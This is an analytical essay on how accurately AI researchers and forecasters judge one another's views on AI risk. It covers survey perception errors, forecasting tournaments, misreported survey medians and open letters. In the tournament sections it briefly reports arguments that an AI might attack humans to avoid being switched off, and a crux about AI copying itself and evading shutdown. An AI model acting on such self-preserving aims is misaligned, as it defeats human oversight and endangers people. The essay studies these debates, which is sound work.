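The idea of asking researchers to predict their colleagues' views came from philosophy. In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online catalogue of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers about 30 classic questions and invited them to predict the results. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) analysed the predictions of 216 philosophers, mostly from leading departments, and found an average error of about 15 percentage points. For example, the philosophers expected 68% of their colleagues to call aesthetic value subjective, but only 46% of those who took a side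 did. They picked the wrong leading view on four questions, and on sixteen others they picked the right one but underestimated its support.

Grace cited these results in *Metasurvey* (2016), a blog post written while AI Impacts was running its first survey of AI researchers. Readers could guess the researchers' median answers on a copy of the questionnaire. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* similarly let readers guess the answers of 44 people working on long-term AI issues before those answers were released. Both exercises were informal, and the guesses came from whoever read the posts. Michael and colleagues instead asked language researchers to predict the views of their own field.

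### What they got right and wrong

| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
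| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | −6 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 58% | 72% | −14 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences, such as linguistics | 53% | 82% | −29 |

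The statement about a nuclear-level catastrophe is the closest to AI risk as the surveys define it. On average, NLP researchers overestimated the share of their colleagues who agreed with it by only one percentage point. Their predictions were also close on both statements about AGI, which Michael and colleagues call a known controversy. Their predictions were much less accurate about scaling, the practice of improving models by using more data and computing power. They thought almost half the field believed that scaling alone would be enough, but only about a sixth did.

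The average prediction was wrong by about 12 points across all 32 statements, but by only about 5 across the four on AGI and AI's largest effects. Most of the error on those four came from the statement about the Industrial Revolution, where respondents underestimated how many colleagues thought AI could transform society.

### How impressive are the close predictions?

When opinion is almost evenly split, someone who knows nothing about the field can come close by guessing 50%. That guess would have been 8 points off on whether AGI should be a priority and 7 points off on whether recent models were steps towards it. The catastrophe statement is better evidence that researchers knew their field, because the same guess would have been 14 points too high.

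The bands also limit the precision of the results. If every respondent had known that 58% of the group wanted AGI to be a priority, they would all have chosen 40–60%, and the average prediction would have been 50%, apparently 8 points too low. Errors of less than 10 points, such as the one on regulation, could therefore come from the bands alone. The error on scaling is too large for that, because even if everyone had meant the lowest number in their band, the average would have been 37%, still 20 points too high.

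An accurate average prediction can also hide wide disagreement. On regulation, 31% of respondents chose the lowest band, predicting that at most a fifth of the group would agree. Individual predictions were generally poor, and greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy. In the 2022 preprint of the paper, Michael and colleagues report that respondents who felt "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, while the "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5. That difference was statistically significant, but the completely confident group did not differ significantly from any other. It also had only about 15 members, so the survey is weak evidence that confident people predict worse.

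Someone who chose 40–60% for every statement would have been off by about 17 points on average, less than even the slightly confident group. Choosing the correct band every time would still have given an error of about 5 points, because predictions were scored at the midpoint of each band. The average of everyone's predictions was off by only 12 points, because some of the individual errors cancelled out. A single researcher's impression is therefore poor evidence of what the field thinks, however sure that researcher sounds.

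### Why they overestimated belief in scaling

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought. Google had recently presented PaLM, one of the largest language models of its time. Researchers were also debating "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods using ever more computing power work best in the long run. People who often heard this view may have assumed that many of their colleagues held it.

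This is plausible, but nobody measured how much attention each view received. Researchers also argued publicly about AGI, yet respondents didn't overestimate support for making it a priority. Perhaps they had heard from both sides about AGI but mostly from enthusiasts about scaling. If so, public debate leads people to misjudge opinion only when they hear much more from one side than the other.

Part of the error probably comes from people's general tendency to guess too close to 50%, which Michael and colleagues also mention. If guesses fell a third of the way from the true figure to 50%, as in the earlier example, respondents would have predicted 28% agreement on scaling, which would explain 11 points of the 30-point error.

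The statement's wording may explain some of the remaining gap. Respondents had reason to disagree if they could think of a single important problem that scaling would not solve. When predicting other people's answers, they may have thought about how enthusiastic colleagues were about large models in general. Such enthusiasm was common, since 57% thought that recent models were significant steps towards AGI. People could make the same mistake about AI risk if they heard colleagues call it a serious problem and concluded that those colleagues expected a catastrophe.

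The gap between predicted and actual agreement may also be evidence of who is right. Michael and colleagues mention a rule, proposed by Prelec and others in 2017, of choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule is meant for factual questions that only a well-informed minority can answer. Applied to this survey, it favours those who doubted that scaling would be enough and those who thought AI could transform society. It favours neither side on the nuclear-level catastrophe, because predicted and actual agreement were almost equal. But tests of the rule on predictions about the future have had mixed results, and Michael and colleagues do not treat its answers as true.

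### Did researchers project their own views?

Michael and colleagues collected the data needed to test for a false-consensus effect, but neither version of their paper compares the predictions made by people who agreed with a statement to those made by people who disagreed.

The published averages still show that projection cannot explain the error on scaling. Suppose that all of the 17% who agreed with the statement predicted the highest possible band, which counts as 90%. For the overall average to be 47%, everyone else must have predicted about 38%:

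(47% − 0.17 × 90%) / 0.83 ≈ 38%

People who rejected the claim therefore overestimated its support by at least 21 points on average. Projection would have led them to underestimate it, so the result looks more like pluralistic ignorance. Similarly, researchers who wanted to draw more on other sciences must have underestimated the size of their own majority by about 20 points or more.

On the nuclear-level catastrophe, by contrast, we can learn almost nothing about projection from the averages. Everyone may have predicted about 37%. But the average would also be 37% if the 36% who found such a catastrophe plausible predicted 56% agreement and the other 64% predicted 26%. The first group would then be 20 points too high and the second 10 points too low, even though the average prediction was almost exactly right. So we can't conclude from this survey that concerned and sceptical researchers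 each had an accurate picture of the field.

Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers, on average, underestimated the share of colleagues who agreed with them by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. This is consistent with the false-consensus effect, because people can underestimate support for their own side and still think it more common than their opponents do, as did the students who preferred to write term papers alone. Most people belong to majorities, so if everyone underestimates majorities, most people will underestimate their own side.

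### Who answered, and when

Respondents predicted the views of all 6,300 authors, but Michael and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the answers of the 5% who took part. Some of the apparent error may therefore come from an unrepresentative sample.

The sample was skewed toward Twitter users and Americans. Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard of the survey (37%), and about three quarters used it to follow NLP research. Michael and colleagues argue that the results are still useful if much of the field's public debate takes place on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. The team also advertised on the Chinese platform WeChat, with little success. Answers could differ widely by location. For example, 61% of respondents in the United States thought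 that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe.

Academics were probably overrepresented too, at 73% of the sample. This could account for some of the error in predicting how many researchers think private firms have too much influence over the field. Respondents predicted 61% agreement, and the actual figure was well over 70%. Among academics 82% agreed, compared with only 58% of people in industry. If the field were split evenly between academia and industry, the true figure would be about 70%, and the prediction would be only 9 points too low. The error about other sciences is harder to explain this way, because even in industry 68% agreed, 15 points more than respondents predicted for the whole field. Michael and colleagues suspect that the error on scaling may partly reflect the shortage of industry researchers, but they don't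 report how many of them agreed with the statement.

In choosing the statements, the team looked for controversial topics, especially ones where people seemed to think they were in the minority or to take agreement for granted. The average error of 12 points may therefore be larger than it would be for ordinary questions about the field.

The survey also took place months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Language models have improved a lot since then, and researchers may have changed their opinions and their ideas of what colleagues think. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so we don't know whether NLP researchers would still predict one another's views on catastrophe so well.

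### Later surveys of AI specialists

Two later surveys put similar questions to smaller groups. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 people in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that participants rated statements about their own views and then rated what "the community believes". Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought the community saw alignment research and making AI more capable as incompatible goals. But they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

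These researchers knew the details of their field's work better than its general outlook, and may have overestimated support for a prominent view about AGI, as the NLP researchers did with scaling. But we can't calculate any error in percentage points, because someone who "somewhat agrees" that the community expects AGI soon could think that 55% or 80% of its members do. The sample is also narrow, since almost all participants came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk.

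*My hobby* describes a less formal test by Leo Gao, an AI researcher. Gao told friends that half the people at the NeurIPS conference wouldn't know what AGI was. To check, Gao asked 38 attendees in 2024 what the letters stood for, and 63% knew. Many people online found that figure surprisingly low. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 78% even if Gao had chosen them at random, so the guess of half may have been right. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people who talk about AGI every day can easily overestimate how familiar it is to other researchers.

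In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked a more exact question and based part of participants' pay on accuracy. The 67 participants estimated how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and predicted the median answer of others with the same kind of expertise.

| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median | Perception error |
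|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 32% | 50% | −18 |
| Researchers on digital minds (18) | 42% | 50.5% | −8.5 |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics (20) | 33.2% | 35% | −1.8 |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30.4% | 15% | +15.4 |
| People with no specific expertise (4) | 32% | 31.5% | +0.5 |

The AI experts' error is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from saying that conscious machines could arrive soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Alternatively, people who hold the view may have been more likely to take the survey, and participants may not have allowed for this.

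Four of the five groups predicted a median of between 30% and 34%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may have shared a rough idea of what experts in general think and adjusted it little for their own group. If so, the AI experts underestimated their colleagues and the forecasters overestimated theirs mainly because the two groups held such different views. There were only seven forecasters, so their error of +15 could easily have been much smaller or larger in another sample.

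## The tournament in which forecasters estimated one another's extinction forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament demanded more of participants than surveys like these, which usually ask people only once what their colleagues think. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters, argued about them in teams, and could earn bonuses for predicting one another's estimates. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

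### A wide gap on AI

Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The tournament's definition of extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other risk, and closest on nuclear war.

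The AI experts were not unusually alarmed, since their 3% is slightly below the 5% that conference authors gave for the next 100 years, although the conference authors' question also covered permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters also took the subject seriously, though someone who knew only their 0.38% figure could misjudge their priorities. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

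Participants revised their forecasts with their teams over the tournament's four stages, and each team summarized its main arguments. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that a system might attack first to avoid being switched off, perhaps with engineered diseases, and would only need to succeed once.

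Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the tournament's format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads.

### How the scoring worked

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. On each question, a participant:

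1. gave their own probability;
2. predicted what the superforecasters would say;
3. predicted what the experts would say.

The organisers then compared the two predictions with the groups' forecasts. The closer they were, the higher the participant's *intersubjective accuracy*.

Suppose a participant puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20%, and predicts median forecasts of 2% among superforecasters and 5% among AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the perception errors are +1.6 and +2 percentage points. The participant's own forecast does not affect these errors, so even someone certain of extinction could score perfectly by predicting both medians correctly.

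With probabilities this small, which guess was more accurate depends on how one measures the error. In percentage points, this participant's guess for superforecasters was slightly closer. In relative terms, the guess for experts was closer, at less than twice the true figure, compared with five times for superforecasters.

The method assumes that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude from it. But participants can predict a group well simply because they know its members.

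### Who overestimated whom

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that "strong AI-risk proponents" overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is the most direct evidence so far that people who are very concerned about AI overestimate others' concern. Their summary omits the size of the error, the cut-off for a strong proponent, and whether sceptics underestimated others' forecasts.

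Sceptics could not have underestimated others' forecasts by much, because even a prediction of 0% would have been only 0.38 percentage points too low for the superforecasters and 3 points too low for the AI experts.

The strong proponents also gave extreme forecasts, but only for the long term. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. That would explain why months of discussion changed so little. However, an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only after it far surpasses humans would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

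*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of the tournament's participants who best predicted others' forecasts with the fifth who did worst. For extinction by 2100 from any cause, not only AI, superforecasters in the best group estimated 0.4% and those in the worst group 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments probably saw less risk.

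### Equal projection could produce the same pattern

Most forecasts in the tournament were low, which weakens this inference. The median forecast for extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, so a participant who saw little risk and assumed that others agreed would have been nearly right.

Suppose that all participants project equally, as in the earlier example where concerned people guessed 44% and sceptics 14%. Each prediction gives 70% of the weight to the group's true median and 30% to the participant's own forecast. For the two expert figures of 1.1% and 32%, the results would be:

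| Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters (error) | Prediction for experts (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1.0% (0) | 4.5% (−1.5) |
| 32% | 10.3% (+9.3) | 13.8% (+7.8) |

The first participant would score far better than the second without understanding anyone's arguments better. So the link between accuracy and low risk estimates doesn't necessarily mean that concerned people are especially biased. To show such a bias, researchers would have to find that concerned people give their own forecasts more weight than sceptics do.

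Projection may not explain everything, though. Projection alone should favour participants whose forecasts lay between the two groups' medians, since they were close to both. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters who predicted others best had a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the five experts who predicted others best had a median of 0.24%. Both are below the superforecasters' overall median of 0.38%. The differences are tiny in percentage points, so projection and chance could account for them. They are larger as ratios and harder to explain, but five experts are too few for a firm conclusion.

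Superforecasters' familiarity with one another probably also raised their scores. They scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Because they also tended to give low risk estimates, their familiarity may explain some of the link between high scores and low estimates.

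Concerned participants may likewise have judged the others by people they knew. A reader of the institute's announcement quoted the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about AI risk, so someone who knew mostly effective altruists could easily overestimate how worried other participants were, through sampling error rather than projection.

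Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have differed from those who left. If so, a participant could have judged expert opinion accurately and still mispredicted the forecasts of the experts who stayed.

### Predicting people and predicting AI

People who are good at predicting other people's forecasts may also be good at predicting events. A single event is a poor test of skill, because a forecaster who correctly gives a 70% chance of rain looks wrong whenever it stays dry. The average forecast of a well-informed crowd may be close to 70% each time, which makes it a steadier benchmark. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* develops this argument and reports that scores based on other people's forecasts worked well in a study of 894 participants.

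But the method depends on the crowd being roughly right. If everyone makes the same mistake about AI, the person who best predicts the crowd may be just as wrong as everyone else.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four on AI's performance in tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

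| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

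The superforecasters were better at predicting other participants' views, but at least in this tournament, that skill did not carry over to forecasting AI progress. Both groups underestimated that progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

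The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so neither side can use the results to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave low risk estimates, but it is hard to treat these as more trustworthy, because accuracy about real events was not similarly linked to low estimates.

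The participants connected AI progress with risk, although progress on tests is not the same as danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median forecast for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If AGI by 2070 now looks more likely than it did in 2022, their original estimates were too low by their own reasoning.

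### Twenty-two people study each other's case

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a follow-up on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which brought together 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

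For eight weeks, the participants read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
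|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the concerned group's five-point drop was not entirely due to the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, though this does not show that either side could estimate how many people accept those arguments. Still, if misunderstanding had kept the two sides apart, weeks of explanation should have brought them closer. People may therefore correct their beliefs about what the other side thinks without changing their own estimates of the risk.

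The two sides disagreed mainly about when AI might become dangerous. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The median probability of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

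Sceptics and concerned participants also differed in their views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they expected humanity to fare badly once AI was far more capable than people.

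Events before 2030 are unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2 points on average.

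Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because forecasters would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. If so, someone who wrongly thought that respected colleagues had become more worried might raise their own estimate for no good reason.

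The word "sceptic" is also misleading because some of these people took AI seriously. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A concerned person could know their exact estimates and still wrongly think they were indifferent.

### When the prediction was too low

People can also underestimate how worried others are. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. The researcher first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research.

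Before the results came out, one commenter on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The actual mean was about 30% and the median 20%, so the perception errors were −16 and −14 points. The commenter had reached the prediction by estimating the answers of MIRI staff and of everyone else separately:

| Group | Predicted mean | Actual mean | Perception error |
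|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff | 40% | 70% | −30 |
| Respondents from other organisations | 7% | 18.7% | −11.7 |

The commenter thus underestimated both groups. The commenter also expected about a quarter of respondents to work at MIRI, but only 19% of those who named an employer did. Expecting too many MIRI staff should have made the prediction too high, so misjudging the mix of respondents cannot explain why it was too low.

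Projection is a better explanation, since the commenter's own answer was only about 4%. But the commenter did not simply assume that others agreed, and said it felt odd to differ from people who knew more about the subject. Some of the error may also come from the sample, because 62% of those contacted did not reply, and the most worried may have been more eager to answer. Another commenter expected an average of about 20%, 10 points too low.

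The commenter who predicted 14% had also collected published estimates of AI risk, most of which were lower than the survey's results. Researchers may hesitate to give high figures under their own names, which would mislead anyone who relied on public statements. However, three earlier anonymous surveys had also found lower estimates, so this hesitation explains at most part of the difference.

The researcher who ran the survey had made the opposite mistake. In 2017 this researcher, who put a high probability on AI risk, estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. The estimate was at least 22 points too high, although opinions may have shifted in between.

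## How survey figures and open letters are quoted by each side

Few people have read a survey of AI researchers. Most learn what experts think from headlines, quotations and open letters, which can mislead them even if they don't assume that experts share their views.

### One median, several versions

In January 2024, many news outlets reported the 5% median from the survey by Grace and colleagues, but not always accurately. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the middle answer of a divided group as if researchers had agreed on it. It also describes the 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. But the 5% covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the median was 10% when the question specified loss of control.

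Two other outlets confused the median with the mean. IT Brew (2024) called the 5% median the experts' "average estimate", and IFLScience called it their "mean prediction". The means were 16.2% for the general question and 14.4% for the next 100 years, both about 10 points higher.

The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reports that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or something equally bad. In fact, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad gave a chance of at least 5%. Among all respondents, 58% did. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* is more accurate, reporting that a majority put the risk at 5% or more. It also quotes Grace as saying that researchers' "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" is more telling than the exact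 percentage.

Between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Readers can easily misremember "a 5% chance" as "5% of researchers" and conclude that only about one researcher in twenty sees a high chance of extinction, which is 33 to 46 points too low.

The claim is still false if "high" means well above 10%. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to the loss-of-control question spanned 29 percentage points. The top of that range must therefore have been at least 29%, so at least a quarter of those asked put the risk that high. Even on the long-run impact question, which had the lowest mean, one researcher in ten gave 25% or more.

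Some respondents dislike how the survey presents their field. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen.

### What prominent people say researchers believe

In 2023, several well-known people concerned about AI risk said that half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traces the claim to AI Impacts' 2022 survey and quotes three versions of it. The technology campaigner Tristan Harris said that half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from "their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark left out the part about control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the view to a survey of "over 700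 top academics".

Harris's percentage was right. Of the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more. But the question also covered disempowerment, which Harris and Tegmark omitted. Tegmark's version fits the general question less well, because the median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 10% or more. Harari gave the number of people who took the survey, not the number who answered this question.

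Sundin dismisses the claim because only 4% of the 4,271 people invited had answered the question, but this is a misunderstanding. AI Impacts explains that the team randomly chose which respondents would see each version, and that nearly everyone answered the questions they saw. The response rate was therefore about 17%, the same as for the whole survey. With 162 answers, chance could move the result by about 8 points either way, but when 661 people were asked the same question in the 2023 survey, the result was 51%.

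Sundin is right that Harris picked the more alarming of two similar questions. In the same survey, 110 of 559 respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad one at least that chance. But this doesn't justify Sundin's title, which denies a claim the survey supported.

LeCun has called it a "simple fact" that those who are terrified of AGI seldom build AI models. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3% had extinction as their main worry, which supports LeCun if that is what being terrified means. If it means thinking that the risk is substantial, the claim is wrong for conference authors, since AI Impacts reports a median risk estimate of at least 5% among respondents in industry as well as in academia.

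Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, errs in the other direction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Soares as saying that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. This leaves out many sceptics, since the median in the 2019 survey of conference authors was 2%, so about half the respondents gave 2% or less. It also presents near-certainty of disaster as one of two main positions, although at most one in ten of the 2023 respondents can have given 90% on the long-run question. Even the safety leaders' median of 25% lies between Soares's two ranges.

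### A prediction about a panel, reported as a probability

Researchers sometimes misdescribe their own results. LEAP panellists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the figure as a 23% chance of the scenario, presenting a prediction about the panel's opinions as a prediction about AI progress. It contrasted the figure with the predictions of AI company leaders, some of whom expected human-level AI by 2026.

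The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If this expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, the share they should expect is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

To answer 23%, the same expert would have to put the chance of rapid progress at only about 5%. Another expert might expect 45% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and nobody to choose it otherwise. That expert would answer 23% if they put the chance of rapid progress at about 50%. So we can't tell from the average of 23% whether the panel thought rapid progress was unlikely.

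The institute corrected its wording, but it had a good reason for asking the question this way. Even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, the institute can count the panel's votes and score each forecast. It pointed out that its main findings also rested on other evidence.

Despite the correction, some of the answers may be probabilities after all. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one respondent admitted misreading it.

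### What a list of signatures can show

Open letters are another common source of beliefs about expert opinion. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. According to TIME, they included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures were enough to disprove any claim that no serious researcher was worried.

The statement did not show how many researchers were worried, or how worried they were. It gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%. It was also weak evidence that concern was growing across the field. In the survey that autumn, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

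In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. The list shows that support for a ban crosses political lines, but the total is almost no evidence of what AI researchers think, because most signatories may not be AI researchers. The demand itself depends on expert opinion, because the ban could not end until someone established that a scientific consensus exists.

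"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is better evidence about the people who build AI, because its signatories work at AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later and reproduces an estimate of what share of staff had signed at three companies:

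| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. The Google figure appears to cover only DeepMind, although some signatories worked elsewhere at Google.

These shares give only a minimum for support. OpenAI would have 350 signatures whether 3.3% of its staff agreed with the letter and all of them signed, or 80% agreed and one in 24 of those signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, or never seen the letter. There was no opposing letter for staff to sign, so we can't compare the two sides.

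The signatories were also not a random sample of staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the day it came out, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 47% of the signatories but only about a fifth of the staff at the three companies in the table. The list included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and 267 people signed anonymously. But according to thezvi, senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, so 4% probably understates support among the people usually counted as experts.

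Some commentators nevertheless treated the letter as evidence of general agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes America's "AI architects" as "converging on a chilling consensus". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of an AI watchdog group as saying there was "strong consensus on this point". There may be a consensus among the companies' leaders, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but we know only that at least 4% of all staff agreed.

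The signatories agreed on less than readers might suppose. In the letter, they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". One OpenAI signatory wrote that they did not favour stopping, while another, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

thezvi argues that the authors kept the wording mild so that more people would sign. Any letter involves this trade-off, which means that its number of signatures can't be used as support for a stronger claim. thezvi does something close to this by concluding that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next". The letter mentions only "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control.

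Other letters can give a different impression of what the industry wants. Willison describes a letter from the same summer that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Six weeks after the letter, Coxon's resignation post brought the subject to a far larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that it had drawn over 110 million views. Hubinger then backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

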